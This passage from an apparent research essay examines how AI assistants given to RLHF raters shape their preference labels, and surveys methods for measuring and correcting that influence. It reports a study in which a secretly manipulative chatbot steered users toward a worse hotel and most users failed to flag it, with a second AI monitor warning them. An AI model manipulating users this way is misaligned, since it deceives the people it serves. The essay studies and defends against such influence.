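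The outlook is worse if the assistant also changes people's views, as the biased autocomplete tool did. Suppose raters give its advice a weight of 0.8, and in each round their own views move a tenth of the way toward it. The gap between the raters and the assistant still closes, but both settle a third of the way from the raters' original views to the first assistant's mistaken one. Further rounds don't remove this error, because the raters now believe it themselves.

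If the advice also has a constant bias b, the loop never settles, and the raters' views move by about b/3 in every later round. Real raters would probably start to resist at some point, but the simple model doesn't include such resistance.

Randomly withholding help would not reveal this kind of change, because the raters who see the advice for a pair and those who don't may all have changed their views in earlier rounds. To detect the shift, a developer would need people who had never used the assistant, or a record of what the raters thought before they started using it. Wu lists the drift of preferences over repeated rounds as a question for future research, and the size of the effect in labelling is unknown.

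### Whether the loop improves or declines

When questions have right answers, agreement with the raters is the wrong goal, because raters can be wrong. In *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024) ask instead whether people with an assistant do better than the assistant alone. If they do, each new model trained on their answers will be better than the last, and if they do worse, each will be worse. The models stop getting better or worse when people neither improve nor worsen their answers.

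There may be several such stopping points, some much better than others, and the first model can determine which one the process reaches. A company that judges its models only by how well they match the human answers can't tell a good stopping point from a bad one.

Sühr and colleagues tested this with the knapsack problem, in which people choose from 18 items to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. They gave 1,408 people up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Some worked alone, and others saw a suggestion from one of six models. Depending on the model, the suggestions averaged 72 to 92 percent of the best possible value.

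People reached about 91 percent without suggestions. With suggestions from the weakest model, which reached 72 percent alone, they reached 89.4 percent. With the strongest model they reached 92.6 percent, hardly better than that model alone. If each model learned to match exactly what people achieved with the previous one, results would therefore rise and level off near 92 percent, even starting from the weakest model.

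Sühr and colleagues did not run that process. They trained all six models on optimal solutions rather than people's answers, and worked out the later rounds from a single round of data. Their task also made the assistant's mistakes unusually easy to correct, because the screen showed the total value of both the person's solution and the model's. Raters who compare two answers about ibuprofen have no such total to check. Even with the totals on screen, people sometimes submitted a solution worth less than the one the model suggested.

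Jain and colleagues' fact-checking results suggest that the process could also produce a worse fact-checker, since raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts would probably have been less accurate overall than the AI alone. A new fact-checker that exactly reproduced those raters' answers would be less accurate than the AI that assisted them. Training on many labels could average out raters' random mistakes, but not the ones they copied from the AI.

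## Whose preferences assisted feedback represents

Researchers can tell whether an assistant improved people's knapsack solutions because every solution has a known value. Most comparisons in RLHF have no such value to check against, so researchers must decide whose preferences a label should represent before they can say that an assistant distorted it.

The ibuprofen case has at least five candidates. The preferences in the table are invented, but none of them is far-fetched.

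| Whose preferences | Answer they prefer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The rater without help | A | It is short and clear |
| The rater after learning about the drug interaction | Probably B | The risk now seems to matter more than brevity |
| The assistant, and through it the developer who trained it | B | Training rewarded caution on medical questions |
| The authors of the rating guidelines | B | Their rules require medical answers to mention serious interactions |
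| The public | A, by 60 percent to 40 | Most people want an answer they can use |

The rater records B, which is the right label if the data should represent the guidelines but not if it should represent the public.

### What raters are there to do

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the extension model, they apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers don't have time to decide. In the evidence model, they give the designers information, such as whether a claim is true or what a community finds offensive. In the authority model, their choices count because they are a representative sample of the population.

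Published projects have used all three. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is an example of extension. In it, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They chose raters partly for agreement with their own labels and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as evidence. Coyne's clearest example of authority is the "jury learning" of Gordon and colleagues, in which a developer chooses which groups of people should determine a model's verdict, and in what proportions.

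Coyne does not discuss raters who have AI assistants, but the three models lead to quite different conclusions about them.

If raters are meant to extend the designers' judgment, assistance is harmless as long as the assistant predicts that judgment well. An assistant that points out the relevant guideline serves much the same purpose as OpenAI's chat room. It hardly matters whether the rater or the assistant thought of B, because the designers wanted neither one's personal opinion. The designers can also label a sample themselves and overrule any label they dislike. The danger is an assistant that favors qualities the designers don't, such as length.

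If raters provide evidence about facts, assistance is acceptable when it makes them more accurate and keeps their mistakes independent. When raters share an assistant's mistakes, each rater can become more accurate while the panel as a whole becomes less accurate, as with the 100 raters who each moved halfway toward an assistant's score.

When feedback is meant to measure a community's views, disagreement among raters is part of the finding. If 60 percent of people prefer A, a dataset in which nearly everyone chooses B is a bad survey. An assistant could help a rater predict what other people find offensive, for example by looking up polls, but it can't help a rater whose job is to report their own view.

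Misattributed authorship is most serious under the authority model, in which Coyne compares raters to a "mini-legislature". Legislators have researchers and advisers, so taking advice does not by itself remove raters' authority. But unlike legislators, who can dismiss an adviser, raters usually can't dismiss an assistant that the developer built into the form. If a thousand people chosen to match the population all copy one assistant, they represent the population no better than a single person copying it would. Coyne calls a mixture of authority and extension "flatly inconsistent", because designers who select, train and overrule raters to match themselves remove the independence that gave the raters authority. A persuasive assistant trained by the designers could also remove that independence, without anyone overruling a rater.

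Coyne recommends different models for different questions. The last column of the table extends that reasoning to an assistant that suggests a verdict.

| Question | What raters should do, according to Coyne | Likely effect of a suggested verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extend the designers' taste | Harmless if the assistant shares that taste |
| Is its advice on a drug dosage correct? | Give evidence about a fact | Useful if raters become more accurate and still make separate mistakes |
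| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | Give evidence about the community's views | Hides disagreement |
| Should it take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? | Decide as representatives | Replaces their decision |

The ibuprofen comparison mixes several of these. The interaction is a fact, the preferred length is a matter of style, and how much risk to accept may be a question for the public. Coyne therefore recommends collecting a separate judgment on each quality. A single click on B can't show which of these judgments the assistant influenced.

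Vague instructions make this worse. OpenAI told its raters to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that this leaves them unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. Raters working alone will resolve the ambiguity differently, whereas an assistant would probably resolve it the same way for every rater, even though nobody had decided that it should.

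Coyne uses "misattribution" for a related problem, in which a company describes its raters as independent experts or representatives while its own preferences still largely determine the labels. The raters then appear partly responsible for a harmful answer. An AI assistant makes this misattribution easier, since the company could truthfully say that a representative panel had approved every label.

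### The argument that assisted judgments are a better target

The unaided judgment has no automatic claim to be the right one. A rater who prefers A only because they have never heard of the interaction would probably want the developer to ignore that preference. The general argument for assistance goes like this:

1. Training should aim at what raters would prefer if they fully understood the answers.
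2. When outputs are difficult, raters can't reach that understanding alone.
3. An assistant can supply the missing understanding without changing what raters care about.
4. Assisted judgments are therefore closer to the right target than unaided ones.

The first premise resembles an old idea in philosophy. On Peter Railton's account, something is good for a person if a fully informed version of that person would want their actual self to want it. Such theories have many critics. In *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues that versions based on informed preferences are more plausible than the critics allow, despite serious conceptual and practical difficulties.

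Even if Fumagalli is right, the theory concerns what is good for the person who has the preferences, and the rater in the ibuprofen case isn't the one taking the tablets. The first premise is also hard to reconcile with the authority model. Elections count the votes of people who haven't read the manifestos, and few of us would accept a system that replaced those votes with an estimate of how better-informed people would have voted.

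The second premise is easy to accept, given how many flaws unaided raters miss. Most of the difficulty lies in the third.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a method that shows how the third premise could be true. A person facing a hard question splits it into smaller ones, gives these to copies of an AI, and decides how to combine their answers into a final one. Developers train the AI to produce that final answer directly, and the improved AI then helps with harder questions. At first the AI answers at random, so the person does all the real work, but later the person mostly coordinates the copies.

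One of their examples is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Copies of the AI could estimate costs, forecast ridership and look for risks. The person would decide how to compare the benefits and which risks to accept. The AI would supply the facts and the person would supply the values, as the third premise requires.

But Christiano and colleagues don't expect that division to last. They write that the AI could eventually help weigh the considerations too, and perhaps choose the smaller questions. To save human effort, they also train a second model to imitate the person's decisions, and use it in the person's place to generate the AI's training data. The values in that data are then the person's only as far as the imitation is accurate.

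Christiano and colleagues' experiments can't show whether the process would preserve a person's values, because a hand-coded algorithm stood in for the person. The algorithm split up five kinds of puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, and the algorithm answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries for each kind of puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. This is good evidence that the method can work when someone knows how to split the problem. Christiano and colleagues say it does not show whether people can split realistic problems. None of the puzzles required anyone to weigh benefits against drawbacks.

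A closely related proposal, recursive reward modelling, applies the idea directly to human feedback. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an AI that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take far too long, so other AIs summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. A person then judges the novel with their help, and the developers train those AIs on human feedback too.

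The paper accepts that the person does a smaller part of the evaluation in each round and leaves more of the details to systems they have come to trust. That smaller part can still be decisive, since someone who asks for a sad ending has settled a good deal about the book. But even whether prose flows well is a matter of taste, and a person who hasn't read the draft has no opinion to compare with the assistant's, so in this example the assistants would supply some of the values as well as the facts.

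*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also warns that the person has to evaluate every aspect of the result, because the new AI might develop any neglected aspect in an arbitrary, undesirable direction. An assistant can cause such an omission. Xu and colleagues saw GPT-5-mini turn a question about a suspicious tutor into ten questions about gardening. The proposed remedy is a second AI that looks for gaps in the list of things to evaluate. That might catch many omissions, but the person would then depend on AIs to know what to care about.

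### Whether an assistant can inform without steering

An assistant can steer a rater using only true statements. Suppose these four statements are true: ibuprofen can weaken some blood-pressure drugs, it can strain the kidneys, one dose rarely harms anyone, and people tend to ignore long warnings. Reading any two would leave the rater better informed, but a rater who only has time for two will probably choose B after reading the first two and A after reading the last two.

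Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, ran a similar experiment with a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the traffic laws and safely overtook a slower car. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of videos, each pairing a faster drive with a more cautious one. All the driving in these videos was legal.

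People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than the safe group did, but the effect was small. If we ignore ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would lean further toward caution than one from the safe group about 65 percent of the time. Each group had only 46 people, the analysis used only answers that people gave with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from a third group that watched no introductory video.

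The shift is reasonable, because a fast route close to pedestrians is a bad thing to teach a clumsy car. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's limitations so that their feedback suits what the system will be able to do. A video informs people if it is typical of the car's driving and sways them if it isn't, but someone who sees only that video can't tell which. A rater who reads one critique of answer A is in much the same position.

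The way information is presented also affects people's judgments. The biased autocomplete tool shifted people's opinions more than a list of the same arguments did, and fact-checkers who saw an AI's reasoning and verdict made errors more often than those who saw only its quotations. So the third premise is false for some kinds of help, and nobody has shown that it is strictly true for any.

Defenders of assisted feedback can fairly reply that raters are never free of influence. Without an assistant, an answer's length or confident tone may determine how they rate it. The argument could therefore rest on the weaker premise that the assistant leaves raters closer to full understanding than they would be without it. For questions of fact, researchers can test this premise by checking raters' judgments against an answer key, and some kinds of assistance pass the test.

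For questions of value, it is hard to say what "closer" would mean. If one rater learns about the kidneys first and another first learns that people ignore long warnings, they may still disagree after both have read everything. Philosophers who define what is good by informed preferences have the same problem. They have to say which way of becoming informed is right, and they can't decide by checking which one leads to the correct values, because on their theory the process is what makes the values correct.

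### Whether there was a preference to distort

The rater may have no existing preference for A for the assistant to override, although the discussion so far has assumed one. Much research suggests that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever comes to mind. In a well-known example, people choose differently depending on whether a description gives a 90 percent survival rate or a 10 percent mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

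Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much of the data used in RLHF has this problem. They distinguish constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", which are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across different wordings, fit with a person's related attitudes, and predict what the person does.

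One rater in a dataset gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and a chatbot offered to help. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

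Those 44 cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is, since the researchers picked them for being inconsistent. A second dataset, in which people scored the harmfulness of prompts, gives a better idea. When two prompts made the same request in different words, 70.8 percent of the paired scores were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7 percent were more than 30 points apart. One person scored two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0, but most people were much more consistent.

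The paper reports that removing highly inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. The raters had no AI suggestions, so suggestions did not cause this effect. For each rater and type of harm, the researchers compared how much the rater's scores varied within that type with how much they varied across randomly chosen prompts. They split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew groups of five and took the majority's verdict, with a score of 50 as the dividing line.

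Drawing groups only from the more consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The more consistent raters also gave scores 13.2 points higher on average, so inconsistency was associated with leniency and was not just random noise.

I would be wary of reading this as proof that the removed raters had no real preferences.

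The measure also penalises raters who distinguish between prompts of the same type. Someone who thinks that one prompt about weapons is trivial and another is deadly will score them differently, which could be a reason to trust that rater. The flips clearly show that the labels depend on whose judgments count. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters in this way would produce a better reward model.

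The interface can also change the preferences people express without changing what they want. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, all participants learned the same scoring rules for a simple driving game and then compared pairs of short paths. A path could score well but leave the vehicle badly placed to reach its goal, so the better path depended on whether people judged the points earned so far or the decisions made.

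In the first experiment, with about 40 people per group, the researchers displayed one of those two measures beside each path without telling people to use it. People's choices moved toward the measure they were shown, compared with the choices of a group that saw neither. In a smaller experiment, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly toward the points, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

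Many assistants show raters something close to a number beside each option. The experiment therefore makes it harder to treat a rater's unaided judgment as a fixed baseline, because even the wording of the question partly shapes it. But the researchers knew that people's values had stayed the same only because they had taught them what to value. Nobody can hold raters' values fixed in that way when the question is how cautious medical advice should be.

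An assistant can make a label misleading even when the rater has no preference to distort. If the rater is undecided between A and B, the accurate label is "no preference", but the assistant turns it into a preference for B. It would do the same for every other undecided rater, whereas their unaided answers would have varied.

Preferences that raters construct during the task also contain information. Suppose no rater has an opinion beforehand, but 60 percent think first of clarity and choose A, while 40 percent think first of safety and choose B. The split reflects what people tend to care about. If an assistant mentions safety to all of them, their choices reflect the assistant's emphasis instead.

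### Three tests of whether a judgment is the rater's own

A judgment that began with an assistant can still become the rater's own, just as most people's opinions began with someone else. Three tests might identify when this has happened. Each seems sensible for some kinds of question but not others, so I'll use three cases to compare them.

In the ibuprofen case, the assistant corrects a factual error. In the second case, a rater compares a playful birthday message with a plain one and switches to the playful one after the assistant praises its humour. In the third, a user's mother has dementia and keeps asking where her late husband is. The rater compares advice to tell her the truth each time with advice to gently change the subject, and switches to the second after reading the assistant's comments.

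One way to tell whose preference a judgment represents is to ask whether the rater would reach the same judgment with a different competent assistant. In the ibuprofen case the rater should, because any competent assistant would find the interaction, so the judgment depends more on pharmacology than on the developer's choice of assistant. But AI systems often share mistakes, so a rater could also reach the same judgment with either assistant because both made the same false claim.

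In the birthday message example, a rater who switches back when a second assistant favors the plain message probably had no firm preference to begin with. A rater who sticks with the playful message may have acquired a taste for it, or both assistants may favor jokes. This test works less well in the dementia case, because people who disagree about honesty will also disagree about which assistants are competent to advise on it. Raters who ignore all advice will also always pass the test, and a rater who changes their mind for a good reason may fail it.

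**Would the rater endorse the judgment after learning of the influence?** If told that the critique changed their choice, the rater in the ibuprofen case would probably say that critiques are supposed to do that. They would say the same about a drug interaction the critique had invented, if they hadn't checked it. With the birthday messages, raters would give their endorsement too readily for it to mean much, since people sometimes defend a choice they never made.

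Asking raters whether they endorse the assistant's influence may not settle the moral question, because the assistant may have changed the standard by which they judge it. Warnings and explanations did not reverse the opinion shifts caused by the biased autocomplete tool, so asking those people for their endorsement might only have collected the shifted opinions again. We could ask what the rater would have thought of the change beforehand, but that would leave out anything worthwhile the rater has learned since. The endorsement test can also fail in the opposite direction, when someone who dislikes AI disowns a sound judgment because it came from an AI.

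One test is whether the rater can defend the judgment with reasons they can check. This works best for the factual error, because the rater can open the drug leaflet and find the interaction. That separates a rater who checked the critique from one who liked its tone. Finding the interaction confirms the fact but doesn't show that B is the better answer.

The test is too strict for the birthday messages. "I like this one better" is a good enough reason, and a rater who has to find another reason may choose the message that is easier to justify.

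In the dementia case, the rater can check whether hearing the news again distresses people like the user's mother, and whether changing the subject calms them. The rater can also consider whether they would accept the same evasion from a doctor, but they can't look up how much weight honesty deserves. An assistant could give accurate, checkable reasons for either answer, and the rater could pass the test with whichever reasons it showed them.

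## How to detect and limit the assistant's influence

A developer has to find out what the assistant changed before asking whether a changed judgment is still the rater's own. This is rarely possible for a single label, because nobody can judge the same pair for the first time both with and without help. But it is fairly easy for a large set of labels, as long as the developer plans for it before labelling starts.

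### Withholding help at random

The simplest method is to hide the assistant's output from raters on a random share of items and compare the assisted labels with the unassisted ones. The platform should still run the assistant on those items and store its output, so the developer can check whether the assistant has more influence when it recommends B than when it recommends A.

With a thousand unassisted judgments, a developer can estimate a share near 60 percent to within about 3 points, and with a hundred, to within about 10. Separate estimates for medical questions and jokes require that many judgments of each. Withholding the assistant makes some labels worse wherever its help improves accuracy.

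Raters also get used to an assistant, and this can distort the comparison. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. In one of their models, the more of an algorithm's advice people have recently seen, the more readily they agree with it.

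Suppose a visible verdict raises new raters' agreement with the assistant by 20 percentage points, and constant exposure eventually adds another 20. In normal use, the assistant then raises agreement by 40 points. If the developer hides the verdict on half of the items, raters get only half the exposure, and comparing items with and without the verdict shows a rise of about 30 points. Hiding it on one item in ten gives about 38. Hiding the verdict on fewer items is therefore cheaper and closer to normal use, but the smaller sample of items without it makes the estimate noisier.

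That model holds only if raters judge as they did before whenever they work without the assistant. If they have picked up the assistant's bias toward cautious answers, their unassisted labels will contain it too. To detect this, Wang and Baiocchi propose randomising raters rather than items. Some raters always have the assistant, some never do, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. Comparing raters who have just lost the assistant with raters who never had it shows any lasting change in their own judgment.

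This design needs more raters and splits them into small groups, so its estimates are less precise. It also assumes the assistant stays the same throughout, but a developer may well update it halfway through a project.

### Varying what the assistant shows

A developer who wants every rater to have help can randomly assign raters to different assistants. If 70 percent choose response A after one assistant's critique and 40 percent after another's, the choice of assistant makes a 30-point difference. But without an unassisted group, the developer can't tell which assistant moved raters away from their own view. If both assistants favour long answers equally, the comparison won't reveal that bias.

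Reversing the assistant's verdict at random would measure its influence on raters more cleanly, as the made-up ratings did in Adomavicius and colleagues' sitcom experiment. It would also add labels that raters gave after bad advice to the dataset, so it belongs in a separate test whose labels the developer does not train on.

The assistant's average influence can hide large differences between raters. *Bias in the Loop* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people extracted greenhouse gas figures from company reports with AI suggestions of varying quality. Participants' attitudes toward AI predicted their performance better than their demographics did. A developer should therefore check whether a moderate average comes from raters who all lean slightly toward the assistant or from a few who accept every suggestion.

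### Recording a first judgment

If raters answer each item before they see the assistant's answer and again afterward, the developer can compare the two responses. However, raters who know they will get help may not try very hard the first time.

In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), 51 Hungarian high-school students judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. They did this in two sessions four weeks apart, one of them with an AI that was correct on 70 percent of the images. In that session they gave an answer, saw the AI's verdict and then answered again. Their first answers were correct 60.4 percent of the time, the same as in the session without AI, so the prospect of help did not make them careless, at least over one session.

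After seeing the AI's verdicts, the students changed 243 of their 2,550 answers. According to the labels of the public image collection, which also supplied the AI's training data, 184 of these changes were from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong. The apparent benefit depends on whose labels are used. A radiologist and two trainees regraded the 50 images and placed 23 in a doubtful category between healthy and diseased. Most of the apparent benefit came from those 23. On the other 27, judged by the panel's grades, the students corrected 61 answers and changed 40 from right to wrong.

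The AI had moved students toward the collection's labels mainly on images that the panel could not place. The panel is also an imperfect standard, since its members often disagreed before they conferred. But the number of changed answers is the same whichever labels are right. Researchers can therefore use a log of first and final judgments to count how often raters change their minds, even on questions of taste, where nobody can say whether the changes were improvements.

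Not every change is due to the assistant, because people sometimes change their minds when they look again. Baltay and colleagues had no control group that answered twice without seeing a verdict. A labelling platform could easily add one by asking some raters to answer again without advice, much as the ICLR experiment left some reviews without feedback.

### When the first judgment becomes the anchor

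A first judgment also affects what the rater does next. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs, each for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start. The other eight had to record their own diagnoses before seeing it.

Those eight revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses. Even where they had disagreed with the AI, they revised only about 5 percent. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they would probably have done better by following it more often. They may have defended their answers because they had already given them, although experts also tend to trust their own reading.

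The table shows how often each group was right about the findings on which Fogliato and colleagues expected radiologists to disagree least.

| | AI shown from the start (% right) | Own diagnosis first (% right) |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96 | 94 |
| AI wrong | 62 | 66 |

Deciding first reduced the AI's influence whether the AI was right or wrong. With so few radiologists, the size of these differences is uncertain. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, so the extra step did not noticeably slow the radiologists down.

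The same data illustrate a threshold method that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe. The method detects an AI's influence by looking for a sudden jump in people's answers at the point where the AI's verdict flips. The radiologists' screen showed a red triangle beside a finding when the AI's confidence reached 60 percent. Among radiologists who saw the AI from the start, the share who reported the finding jumped by 24 percentage points at that threshold.

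The 13-point gap between the groups is a better estimate of the triangle's effect than this 24-point jump alone. The jump was 11 points among those who decided first, and they changed so few answers after seeing the triangles that most of those 11 points must have had another cause, such as real differences between the findings. A developer who relied on the threshold alone would have overestimated the effect by roughly a factor of two.

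### What a log can and can't show

A platform can log every critique it displays, how long it stays on screen, and whether the rater accepts, edits or dismisses it. This log alone shows that the rater was exposed to a critique, but not whether it influenced them. A rater who accepts "B is better" may have preferred B already, and some people who accepted none of the biased autocomplete tool's suggestions seem to have shifted their opinions anyway. The log is evidence of influence only if the platform also withholds critiques at random, varies the display, or records the rater's judgment before showing a critique.

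A developer also cannot replace these methods by asking raters to report when an assistant tries to steer them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 150 people planned a trip and prepared a presentation with a chatbot that was secretly manipulative. For example, it promoted a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80 percent flagged none of the manipulative messages.

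Logging also matters because an interface may only briefly show where words came from. Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, built a writing tool that displays AI suggestions in grey and turns them black, like the rest of the text, once the writer accepts them. Their 176 participants felt less ownership of texts they wrote with AI help than of an email they wrote alone, although the kinds of text also differed. When the suggestions imitated a participant's own style, the feeling of ownership partly recovered, and the AI's share of the text rose by about five percentage points. People can therefore feel more like the author of a text even when they wrote less of it. An assistant that learned how a rater writes justifications could have the same effect, and it could be detected only from a stored record.

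Even a sparse log can contain possible signs of the assistant's influence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for a different hidden influence, the stress raters may suffer when their work includes disturbing material. They suggest looking for preferences that drift during a work session, or that shift for many raters at once after a change in the instructions or the model. An audit for AI influence could look for similar shifts after updates to the assistant. If raters start to prefer longer answers on the day of an update, while the questions stay similar, there is good reason to suspect the assistant's influence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that such patterns can't prove a cause. Their audit is a plan, and they don't yet have evidence that stress has biased any particular model's training data.

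### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing measures make people stop and think when they decide. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such measures with 199 online workers. The workers saw pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly three-quarters of the time.

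Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI's confidence was low. Under the forcing designs, workers had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient. The last row is a rough calculation from the two rows above it.

| | No AI (%) | Suggestion shown at once (%) | Forcing designs (%) |
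|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| AI wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| AI right | 40 | 72 | 67 |

Forcing recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy that workers lost when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly, probably because workers also relied less on the AI when it was right. This may still be a good trade-off for a developer who wants independent human judgment.

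The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a delay. Workers who liked and trusted the system more also did worse when it was wrong, which makes rater satisfaction a poor way to choose between designs.

Later results are mixed. In *AI Watchdog*, a second AI monitored the manipulative chatbot and warned some participants when it detected a trick. Participants without warnings followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. Those who could dismiss the warning followed 53.7 percent, and those who had to write a reply before continuing followed 63.0 percent. The last figure did not differ significantly from either of the others, so there is no evidence that requiring a reply helped more than a dismissible warning, though the groups were small. The dismissible warning worked where the warnings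 about the autocomplete tool had failed, perhaps because it appeared at the moment of the trick.

The paper also cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models in decisions, notes that forcing sometimes increases over-reliance.

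Some products already require people to make an initial decision before they see the AI's. *DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) presents a tool for assessing documents such as research papers and grant proposals, in which reviewers must finish their own evaluation first. The tool then displays the two evaluations side by side and logs what reviewers do. The developers demonstrated it on one research paper but did not test whether it makes reviewers more independent.

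On this evidence, I would ask raters for a first judgment mainly because it measures the assistant's influence with little extra work. Whether it also improves labels depends on how often the assistant is right and how stubborn the raters are. A developer could collect first judgments on a random share of items, which would limit the anchoring those judgments cause and show how large it is.

### Taking the verdict off the screen

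A developer can also show raters evidence without a verdict, the form of help that did no measurable harm when Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was wrong. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores a related approach called evaluative AI, in which the system helps people weigh the evidence for different answers instead of recommending one. Leaving out the verdict removes what raters could most easily copy, but the assistant still influences them by choosing which facts they see. So the developer still has to withhold the evidence on some items to measure its effect.

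Showing an argument for each side should make the selection less one-sided, although the evidence from Jain and colleagues and from Recchia and colleagues is thin. An assistant trained to be cautious may still argue better for the cautious answer. The developer should at least randomise which argument comes first, so that any advantage of the first position does not always favour the same side and the developer can measure it.

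### Correcting the labels afterwards

If a developer already has a large set of assisted labels, a small unassisted sample can show how far off they are. In an invented example, a dataset contains 10,000 pairs, each with a short answer, A, and a long one, B. Assisted raters preferred A in 30 percent of the pairs. The developer draws 400 pairs at random and has different raters judge them without the assistant. These raters prefer A in 58 percent of the sample, whereas the assisted raters had preferred A in 31 percent of it.

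corrected share = unassisted share in sample + (assisted share in full set − assisted share in sample)

corrected share = 58 + (30 − 31) = 57 percent

The standard error is about 3.4 points if the two judgments of each pair are unrelated, so the true figure probably lies between 50 and 64 percent. The correction assumes that the unassisted judgment is the target. If A often omits a dangerous drug interaction and unassisted raters overlook the omission, correcting the labels restores the raters' mistakes.

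The formula also shows that the assisted labels contribute little here. The 400 unassisted labels alone give 58 percent, with a standard error of 2.5 points. Adding the other 10,000 labels moves the estimate by one point and makes it less certain. The correction reduces the standard error only if raters' assisted and unassisted judgments of the same pairs correlate above about 0.5. With shares as far apart as 58 and 31 percent, the correlation can't exceed 0.57, and even the best weighting would reduce the error only to about 2 points. Assisted labels can add less to an unassisted sample when the assistant has changed more of them.

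Real errors would probably be larger, because labels from the same person tend to be similar. The formula for the effective number of raters also applies to labels grouped by rater. If the 400 unassisted labels came from 20 raters who gave 20 each, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same rater, they would be equivalent to only about 138 independent labels.

A reward model needs more than an average, though. It has to learn which kinds of answer people prefer for which kinds of question, and 400 pairs can't cover many of these. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, extend the same idea to training. They start with the penalty that a model gets for failing to match a large set of AI labels. They then use a smaller set that has both AI and human labels to estimate how far the AI labels distort that penalty, and subtract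 the distortion:

corrected penalty = penalty on all AI labels − (penalty on the sample's AI labels − penalty on the sample's human labels)

If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, the method also reweights them to resemble the rest.

To test the method, Xia and colleagues randomly swapped 40 percent of the labels in existing datasets, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. They trained language models directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, and an AI judge compared the resulting summaries with reference summaries. A model trained on the mixture without correction won 65.0 percent of the comparisons. A model trained with the correction won 78.8 percent, close to the 80.4 percent for a model trained on all the original labels.

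This is a large gain, but random swaps are easier to deal with than an assistant that always favours long answers. A further test used a small language model's labels as the biased feedback and a larger model's in place of human ones, and the gain was smaller, from 72.3 to 79.1 percent. Neither test included a model trained only on the correct fifth, so we can't tell whether the biased labels were worth keeping. Xia and colleagues prove that a second version of their method can beat human labels alone, but they assume that the AI's estimates of human preferences become accurate as the data grow, which a lasting bias would prevent.

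This work did not involve raters using an assistant. The method should apply to them in principle, since the formula doesn't depend on why the labels are biased, but it needs both an assisted and an unassisted label for every pair in the sample. An AI can easily add its own labels, but an assisted label takes another person's time unless the sample comes from pairs that assisted raters have already judged.

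### What developers disclose, and what a record should contain

All these methods depend on information that preference datasets seldom include. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, comparisons often come with timestamps and less reliably with rater identities, but data on workload, breaks and what the rater saw earlier are usually missing.

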